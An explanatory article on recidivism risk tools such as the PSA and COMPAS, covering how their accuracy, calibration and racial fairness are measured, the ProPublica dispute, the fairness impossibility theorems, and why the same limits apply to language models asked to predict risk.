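# What the record of recidivism prediction tools teaches about AI models in justice systems

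## How risk tools work and how their accuracy is measured

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, parole boards, prisons and police have used these instruments in some form for about a century. More recently, researchers have given the same task to language models such as GPT and Claude, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on text and not built to predict risk. The older tools are the natural place to start in judging this use of language models, because researchers have had decades to compare the tools' scores with what people went on to do.

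In the United States, many people first encounter a risk score at a bail hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool, and nearly half had adopted one within the previous five years. After a conviction, a score can influence the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the sentence, and restrictions such as electronic tagging. Prisons use scores to set security levels and assign treatment places, and probation offices use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. Parole boards adopted them early, and a 2004 survey found them in use in 23 of the 32 US states that had parole. Police departments use related methods to forecast where crime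 will occur or to list people they expect to be involved in violence. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) notes that Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have their own tools.

These tools replaced unaided professional judgment in many places because psychologists had compared the two since the 1950s and usually found the statistical rule more accurate. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) considers that research alongside the conditions in American bail courts. In the United States, police and courts jail more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and a judge usually has a few minutes to read the record and decide. Published factors and weights can also be inspected, unlike a hunch. The statistical rule may explain only part of the tools' advantage,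 though. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies from 13 countries and found that actuarial tools, which apply a statistical rule fitted to past cases, did no better than structured checklists that leave the final rating to a professional.

### Building a points scale

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a good example because its whole formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, paid for its development and gives it to courts for free. Its developers finished it in 2013.

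They began by choosing three outcomes: failure to appear, new criminal arrest and new violent criminal arrest, all before the current case ends. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and a new arrest includes a citation or summons even if the person is not taken to jail.

According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers assembled 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, covering 2001 to 2011, and used about half of them. They dropped incomplete records and people who had stayed in jail until trial, because nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed court (researchers call this the selective labels problem). They then tested hundreds of candidate factors, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Information that required interviewing the defendant did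 not improve the predictions, so the final factors come only from the current case and the criminal record. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the formula leaves out race, ethnicity and geography.

The weights came from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It fits an equation of the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

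where p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a factor such as a pending charge (1 if present, 0 if not), and the computer chooses each b so that the equation matches the past cases as closely as possible. Raising e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 takes someone from a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to a 33% chance (odds of 1 to 2). The PSA's developers based the points on these odds ratios and rounded them, to make scoring easier and to help the scale carry over to new places. The sum of points is therefore a rough copy of the fitted equation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the result:

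| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent, and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
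| Prior violent conviction (1 or 2 / 3 or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Failure to appear in past 2 years (1 / 2 or more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Failure to appear more than 2 years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. On the scale for new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed court date, for a total of 7. The pending charge adds the most points, though it may never lead to a conviction. A conversion table turns 7 points into a score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and in the developers' data 48% of people with that score had a new arrest. If he were 23, with everything else the same, he would have 5 points and a score of 4, and 30% of people with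 that score had a new arrest.

The last step is to set thresholds, the scores at or above which officials treat a person as high risk. The PSA has a built-in threshold for violence, where a scaled score of 4 or more triggers a "violence flag". For the other two outcomes, each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. A regression can't produce this table because it depends on how many people a county is willing to detain to prevent one arrest, which is a political choice. Judges remain free to depart from the table.

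Most of these tools are older and simpler than artificial intelligence, though newspapers often describe them that way. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found only one deployed system in this field that clearly used modern machine learning, a model at Pennsylvania's parole board that averages many decision trees. This is partly because complex methods gain most on rich data such as images or text, while age, charges and prior record make a short list of numbers. Wang and colleagues tested this on records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida, across twelve versions of the prediction problem. Models too complex for a person to read did not significantly outperform models that fit on a page. Location made more difference, since models trained in one state tended to do worse in the other.

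### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 defendants

Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 released defendants one of four scores, and researchers then follow them for a year. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Score | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest | Share with new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 2 | 300 | 45 | 255 | 15% |
| 3 | 250 | 65 | 185 | 26% |
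| 4 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group in which the event occurs, here 20%. A threshold of 3 classifies 400 people as high risk. Of these, 125 have a new arrest and 275 do not.

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had labelled high risk, here 275 of 800, or 34%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it had labelled low risk, here 75 of 200, or 38%. The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who had a new arrest, here 125 of 400, or 31%. The 275 false positives are therefore 34% of the people without a new arrest but 69% of the people labelled high risk. Much of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, was about which denominator matters.

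Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a threshold of 4, the false positive rate falls to 11% and the positive predictive value rises to 40%, but the tool misses 140 of the 200 people with a new arrest, a false negative rate of 70%. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor guide because labeling every defendant low risk would be 80% accurate, while the tool is 65% accurate at a threshold of 3 and 77% at 4.

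Researchers therefore prefer a measure that needs no threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. The table yields 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without. In 88,875 of them the person with the new arrest has the higher score, and in 37,000 the two scores tie. Counting each tie as half gives 107,375 out of 160,000, an AUC of 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

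An AUC between 0.65 and 0.70 gives a judge modest but real information about a defendant. An AUC of 0.67, for example, does not mean the tool is right 67% of the time about a given defendant. The score lets the judge move her estimate of the defendant's chance of a new arrest from the 20% average to 10%, 15%, 26% or 40%. Over thousands of cases, that could change who sits in jail, but it settles little about any one defendant. Even at the top score, six in ten people had no new arrest, and 30 of the 200 arrests were of people with the lowest score.

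A tool is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of people scored at 30% reoffend. Poor calibration barely affects the AUC. Suppose a second county adopts the invented tool and its printed probabilities, and has the same spread of scores but half as many new arrests at every score. The tool still ranks people about as well, so the AUC falls only from 0.67 to 0.65. But when a judge there reads "40%" on a report, the person's actual chance of a new arrest is 20%. Across the county, the tool predicts 200 new arrests and 100 occur.

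High-risk labels are less often correct when the predicted event is rare. Most validation studies find that only 1% to 3% of released defendants, or fewer, are arrested for a new violent crime before trial. With the error rates from the threshold of 3 and a base rate of 2%, the tool would label about 350 in 1,000 people as high risk for violence. Only 12 or 13 of them would then be arrested for a violent crime, a positive predictive value under 4%. Arrest rates among flagged people were also low in the PSA's development data. Of those with a violence score of 4, where the flag begins, 4.3% had a new violent arrest, compared with 11.1% at the top score of 6.

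### What the reviews found

Systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets stated criteria, find that most tools are about as accurate as the invented one. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues covered 73 samples and 24,847 people, many of them psychiatric patients, and reported AUCs of 0.66 for tools that predict any offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offending. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 tools and gave most weight to studies with more than 500 people and no tool developer among the authors. AUCs in those studies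 ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The range for the LSI-R, a questionnaire-based scale widely used for probation and sentencing, was 0.58 to 0.69. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs.

The reviewers describe these similar numbers very differently, partly because of a labelling convention. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues call the validity of pretrial tools "good to excellent", while the 2022 sentencing review uses "poor to moderate". According to the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, researchers in this field commonly label an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything from 0.71 "excellent". The invented tool is "good" on that scale, although most people in its highest-risk group were not arrested. Fazel's team declined to use such labels, arguing that benchmarks are inconsistent and that an adequate figure depends on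 what officials do with the score.

The 2012 review counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as predicted to offend. On that basis, the violence tools identified 92% of the people who later offended violently, but also flagged 64% of those who did not. Of the people flagged, 41% went on to commit violence. For sexual offending the figure was 23%, and for any offending it was 52%. Low ratings were much more reliable, since 91% of people rated low risk for violence committed none. The reviewers concluded that the tools can screen out low-risk people and roughly sort groups by risk, but cannot safely decide an individual case. Well-regarded scores for heart disease have similar AUCs, as the reviewers pointed out, but errors in those scores seldom lead to anyone losing their liberty.

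Defenders of the tools argue that they should be compared with a hurried judge. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin make that case in reply to the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted pretrial tools but called for their abolition in 2020, describing the scores as "very weak guesses about the future". The AUCs do not support the strongest version of that complaint, because they show that the tools rank people better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether the tools rank people better than judges do.

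The larger gap in the evidence is on calibration. Of the 36 studies in the 2022 review, only two reported it, both for Static-99, a scale for men convicted of sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, nearly the same error as the invented tool made in its second county. In the other, the ratio was 1.3. For every other sentencing tool in the review, courts could not learn from these studies whether "high risk" meant a 30% chance or a 70% chance. Wang and colleagues did check the calibration of the PSA's new-arrest score in Kentucky, using new convictions within two years as the outcome. The score failed at its higher values, which are the most likely to keep someone in jail.

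Researchers have not built or tested machine-learning models more carefully than older tools. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a review published in July 2026 by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, covered 40 models and found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98. Only 8 of the 38 studies reported calibration, and only 3 tested a model on data from another place or period. Half the models had fewer than ten outcome events for each factor considered, which makes a model likely to fit chance patterns in its dataset, so the AUCs near 0.98 deserve little trust.

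### Arrests in place of offences

All of these measures compare a score with a record of arrests, charges or convictions. If police never learn of an offence, or never solve it, the person is recorded as not having reoffended. This happens more often for some people than for others, so the tools can rank people incorrectly as well as understate their risk.

If 30% of people in each of two groups commit a new offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, the records will show reoffending rates of 15% and 7.5%. A tool calibrated perfectly to those records would rate the first group as twice as risky. It would also pass every validation test described earlier, because those tests use the same records.

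Drug offences come close to this picture. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) calculates enforcement rates by dividing the marijuana incidents that police recorded in each county by the number of days on which residents used the drug, as estimated from a national survey. In about 70% of some 2,080 counties, the rate for Black people was more than twice the rate for white people. Differences in buying habits account for part of the gap. Young Black men in the survey bought marijuana more often than young white men, and more often in public or from strangers, where police are more likely to notice. When the researchers counted only days on which people bought marijuana in public, the number of counties with a Black-to-white ratio above two fell from 1,494 to 574.

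For this reason, many researchers prefer to validate tools against arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest more often when the offender was white (56% of incidents) than when the offender was Black (42%). Much of the difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

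Two people equally likely to commit an assault can have very different chances of a recorded failure depending on the city they live in, and a tool trained on statewide data would treat that gap as a difference in dangerousness. Arrest rates also vary by type of crime. About a quarter of the rapes in the data led to an arrest, compared with roughly 70% of the murders, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools trained on arrests may severely understate the risk from sex offenders. It is therefore hard to say in general which way the racial error runs. A tool that predicts any arrest, including drug arrests, probably overstates the relative risk of Black defendants, while one that predicts only violent arrests could understate it.

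Desmarais, Monahan and Austin recommend testing tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reported offending as well as arrests. Charges and convictions mostly begin with police work, so they have much of the same gap as arrests between recorded and actual offending. Self-reports don't depend on police work, but people have reasons to conceal offences. The sentencing studies that Fazel's team reviewed relied mainly on official records.

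## COMPAS in Broward County: two measures of fairness that cannot both be met

Journalists at ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, used arrest records of this kind to test COMPAS, which Broward County applies to people booked into its jail. Northpointe (since renamed equivant), the company that sells COMPAS, keeps the formula secret, so the journalists compared its scores with outcomes. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. The same records could support both claims. Within months, researchers proved that no tool could meet both sides' definitions of fairness while the two groups had different rearrest rates, unless it predicted perfectly.

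The story opens with two arrests, each over goods worth about $80. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had four juvenile misdemeanors on her record when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when he shoplifted tools. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending 8 out of 10 and Prater's 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

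A pair like this can't show racial bias, so the case against COMPAS rests on the other defendants. Any tool with an AUC near 0.7 ranks many pairs in the wrong order, and Borden and Prater differ in age as well as race. In the journalists' statistical model, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", with record, race and sex held equal. This effect was larger than the one they found for race.

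### ProPublica's test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores that the county sheriff released for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to court records running to April 1, 2016. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that just under 4% were wrong.

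They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested that person for a new offence within two years, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the same period. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica set its threshold at 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as high risk, citing a line in the company's guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both. For 7,214 people the journalists had what they took to be a full two-year record. The results for Black and white defendants were:

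| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1–4, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Score 5–10, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score 1–4, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score 5–10, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. The separate COMPAS score for violence had a similar imbalance, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Only about a fifth of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

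A difference in criminal records might explain the gap, so the journalists also fitted a regression. Comparing people of the same age, sex, record, current charge and later outcome, they found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to score 5 or above.

None of this measures what judges did with the scores, but some retellings claim more than the data support. For example, *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, says that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole as a result, but the journalists did not study sentences or parole.

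### The reply from Northpointe and its defenders

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that the journalists used error rates that ignore the two groups' different base rates. It preferred to measure how often a high-risk label is correct, which is similar for the two groups, at 63% and 59%.

Three researchers with no stake in the product reached a similar conclusion from the same files. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, took 5,278 Black and white defendants and calculated the share with a new arrest at each COMPAS level:

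| COMPAS level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Knowing a defendant's race as well as the score did not significantly improve the forecast. By the standards psychologists use for educational and employment tests, these results indicate an unbiased test. The two groups' rates matched less closely for violent arrests. Black defendants had higher rates at every score level (47% against 38% at the highest), so a given score slightly understated their rate of violent rearrest relative to white defendants.

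Flores and colleagues also objected that the journalists had tested the two recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Broward County, which was using the scales on those same people.

Their objection to the threshold is weaker. They argued that an analyst should also try counting only "high" scores, 8 and above, as high risk. When they did this, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a wider ratio than before, and the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%.

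The journalists and Flores's team also ran their regressions in opposite directions. The journalists tested whether scores differed by race among people with the same outcome, while Flores's team tested whether outcomes differed by race among people with the same score. A false positive rate and a positive predictive value differ in the same way, because the first groups people by what they did and the second by what the tool predicted.

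ProPublica replied that it had allowed for base rates, and pointed to the likelihood ratio, which is the share of defendants later rearrested who had been labeled high-risk, divided by the share of all other defendants who had been. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The journalists concluded that a white defendant labeled high-risk was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same label. But in their own table, 59% of white defendants labeled high-risk reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

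A likelihood ratio multiplies the starting odds of a new arrest, and those odds differ between the two groups. Among white defendants, 966 had a new arrest and 1,488 did not, so the starting odds were 0.65 to 1. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 1.45 to 1, or a probability of 59%. Black defendants start at 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70 to 1, or 63%. The label therefore has to be more informative about white defendants to bring them to nearly the same probability as Black defendants.

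### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this pattern isn't unique to COMPAS. The argument starts with any group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend, and any method that labels some of them high risk.

1. There are pN people who will reoffend. The method misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) and catches the rest, so the number of correct high-risk labels is pN × (1 − FNR).
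2. For every PPV correct labels (PPV is the positive predictive value) there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate, FPR, divides that number by the people who will not reoffend, of whom there are (1 − p)N. The N cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The figures from Broward County fit as follows:

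| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The products equal the 45% and 23% false positive rates that the journalists reported. They must match because the formula only rearranges the definitions, but its terms show where the gap comes from. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The base-rate term is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants, and the share of reoffenders flagged by the tool is 1.38 times as large. The slightly better predictive value for Black defendants narrows the gap, multiplying the ratio by 0.85. A tool with the same predictive value and false negative rate in both groups would still have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

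If the base rates differ between groups, at least one of the other three quantities (positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate) must differ too. Chouldechova lists three ways to choose which will differ, and her formula can be used to calculate the resulting disparity for each.

A designer could set the predictive value for Black defendants at the white level of 59% and lower their false positive rate to 23%, but the tool would then miss 68% of the Black defendants who are arrested again, up from 28%. If the designer instead matched predictive value and the false negative rate to the white levels, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be 38%.

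The last option is to equalise both error rates and accept unequal predictive values. If Black defendants had the white error rates, 384 fewer of them would get a mistaken high-risk label, but the tool would miss 375 more who did have a new arrest. Of the Black defendants still labelled high risk, 70% would have a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white ones. Chouldechova thinks this option may be the best in some cases, and notes that a court could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each race. Defenders of COMPAS would call that bias, because two people with the same score would get different labels based on their race.

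### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so that nobody can escape the problem by doing away with the threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group separately.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
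- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A hypothetical tool shows how the conditions conflict. It gives everyone a score of either 30% or 60%. In both groups, exactly 30% of the people with the lower score and 60% of those with the higher score reoffend. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 51%, 700 people must have the higher score for the average to be 51%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 39%, only 300 do. Four in ten people with the higher score do not reoffend, which is 280 people in the first group and 120 in the second. As a result, people who do not reoffend have an average score of 47% in the first group and 36% in the second, even though the scores are accurate in both.

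The general proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ, so the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the left side becomes zero divided by zero and the equation no longer constrains p.

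The theorem has two exceptions. One is perfect prediction, in which everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%. The other is equal base rates, in which case a tool can meet all three conditions, if only by giving everyone the same score, but will not necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. In Broward County, COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.70 and the base rates were 12 points apart, so neither exception applied, even approximately.

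### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't settle which measure to use, and the right choice depends partly on what officials do with the score. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, she has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group. COMPAS had this defect in Broward County, though for sex rather than race. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated "high" reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A judge who assumed that "high" meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk.

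Error rates matter more to the people who bear the consequences. Chouldechova considers a rule under which everyone labelled high risk receives a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalties for Black and white defendants then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, Black defendants with no future arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Among those who are arrested again, the difference would be 2.4 months. Differences in criminal record account for only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest who had the same age, sex, charge level and number of prior offences, she found that the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

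Her calculation assumes that a high score harms the defendant. Some probation offices use scores to decide who gets treatment or job training, where a false positive means someone receives help he didn't need. False negatives would then be the more worrying error, and in Broward County they were more common among white defendants.

False positive rates also have a weakness as a measure of fair treatment, because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black residents for trivial reasons, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended. The Black false positive rate would have dropped from 45% to 29%, even though the same 805 people would still have been wrongly labelled high risk and 1,000 more people would have gone through the jail.

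Forcing the error rates to match also reduces public safety. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used the Broward County records to show that this reduction can be large, because a court that equalises error rates must release some people with higher scores while detaining others with lower ones. That argument depends on the quality of the scores, which in turn depends on the quality of the arrest data behind them.

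Both the theorem and the dispute take as given the base rates of 51% and 39%, which measure arrests rather than reoffending. Chouldechova points out that US police clear only about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so unequal policing could account for part or all of the difference between the groups. For example, if 60% of both groups reoffended, and police arrested 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, and policing would have produced the conflict between the measures.

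Nobody knows how close this is to the truth in Broward County. The measure of recidivism included minor offences such as driving with an expired licence, for which the Black base rate is probably too high relative to the white one, as with marijuana. For violence, the arrest data that Fogliato's team studied suggest the opposite. The theorem holds for whatever outcome a researcher uses, whether or not that outcome is a fair record of what people did.

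### An error in the data

The base rates were also wrong because of a data-processing error that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting defendants according to the date the county scored them. The court records stopped at the start of April 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014, could have a full two years of follow-up. The journalists applied that cutoff only to people with no new arrest. Someone scored in October 2014 was therefore included in the two-year file only if police arrested them again before the records ended.

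This added 998 people to the file, every one of them a recidivist. When Barenstein removed them, the two-year recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effects by race were:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
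| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The story's most famous finding still holds without the 998 extra people. Removing them could not change the false positive rates, because those rates involve only people with no new arrest, and the journalists had selected those people correctly. It barely changed the false negative rates, because the 998 had almost the same mix of scores as the other recidivists.

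The correction slightly weakens the company's defence, since the gap in predictive value grows from four points to six. The most practical change is to the meaning of the label, because the rearrest rate among all defendants with a score of 5 or more falls from 61% to 52%. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores's team had both reanalysed the files without spotting the problem, so the rearrest rates they published are also too high. By then the files had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Anyone who tests a new predictor, including a language model, on the uncorrected files will measure its calibration against a rearrest rate that is too high.

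### Lay people given the same defendants

Northpointe and its critics were arguing over how COMPAS distributes its errors. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked whether a specialised tool was needed. They took 1,000 of the Broward County defendants and recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each one would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile record.

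Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When the researchers pooled the roughly 20 predictions for each defendant, the participants' accuracy rose to 67%. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes that as statistically the same as COMPAS. The pooled predictions matched the software's for 69% of the defendants, so for nearly a third of them the prediction depended on which one a court consulted.

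Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 features. The company, equivant, disputed that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. This corrects the description of COMPAS but does little to rebut the finding that the simple formula did about as well. That finding also fits what Wang's team found in Kentucky and Broward County, where short formulas matched complicated ones.

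Other researchers thought the experiment's conditions had favored the participants. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the descriptions contained little except known risk factors, whereas a judge has to find them among letters, reports and arguments. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released. Participants received $1, plus a $5 bonus if their accuracy passed 65%. Individually, they were still slightly less accurate than COMPAS, and the difference was statistically significant.

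Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions like the original ones, they got nearly the original result: 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. Without feedback, people still managed 62%. The picture changed when the task was to predict arrests for violence, which only 11% of the defendants had. COMPAS was then 89% accurate, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%, because they kept predicting far too much violence even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the base rate. (Predicting that nobody will be violent is also 89% accurate.)

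Extra information did not help people either. Lin and colleagues added facts about work, education and drug use to the descriptions in one dataset, then measured what share of the eventual recidivists each method ranked in the riskier half. People ranked 58% of them there, not much better than chance. The LSI-R, an established questionnaire, ranked 74% there, and a regression fitted to the same facts ranked 80%. Lay people can thus match a risk tool when someone has already picked out the few facts that matter and about half the defendants reoffend, but neither condition holds in most courts.

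The participants' errors matter more for the theorem than their accuracy. The descriptions did not mention race, yet Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both the participants and COMPAS had a false positive rate of close to 40% for Black defendants and a lower rate for white defendants. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel attributes this to Black Americans being more likely to have prior convictions, a difference that anyone who predicts from prior convictions will reproduce. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that when the researchers told a second group each defendant's race, accuracy was 66.5% and the errors were uneven in the same direction.

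### Why the limit applies to language models

Chouldechova's identity depends only on who got which label and who reoffended, not on how the labels were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result covers human decision-makers as well as algorithms. The answers of a language model that reads a case file and replies "high risk" or "low risk" can be sorted into the same four categories as the predictions of COMPAS or a crowd of online workers. If the groups have different base rates and the model's answers are imperfect, its predictive values or error rates must differ between the groups.

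Instructions to disregard race can't remove this constraint, and neither can deleting race from the file. COMPAS does not use race as an input, and the first group of participants never saw it. Such steps may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing a model from giving different treatment to two people who differ only in race.

Greater accuracy would narrow the gap in false positive rates but not close it. Suppose a predictor caught 90% of reoffenders in both groups and 90% of its high-risk labels were correct. With the original Broward County base rates, its false positive rates would be about 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. The ratio would still be 1.63, but the gap would be 4 percentage points instead of 21, and far fewer people of either race would be wrongly labelled. No instrument in the reviews of risk tools comes near that level of accuracy.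 Researchers have since tested language models on these same defendants.

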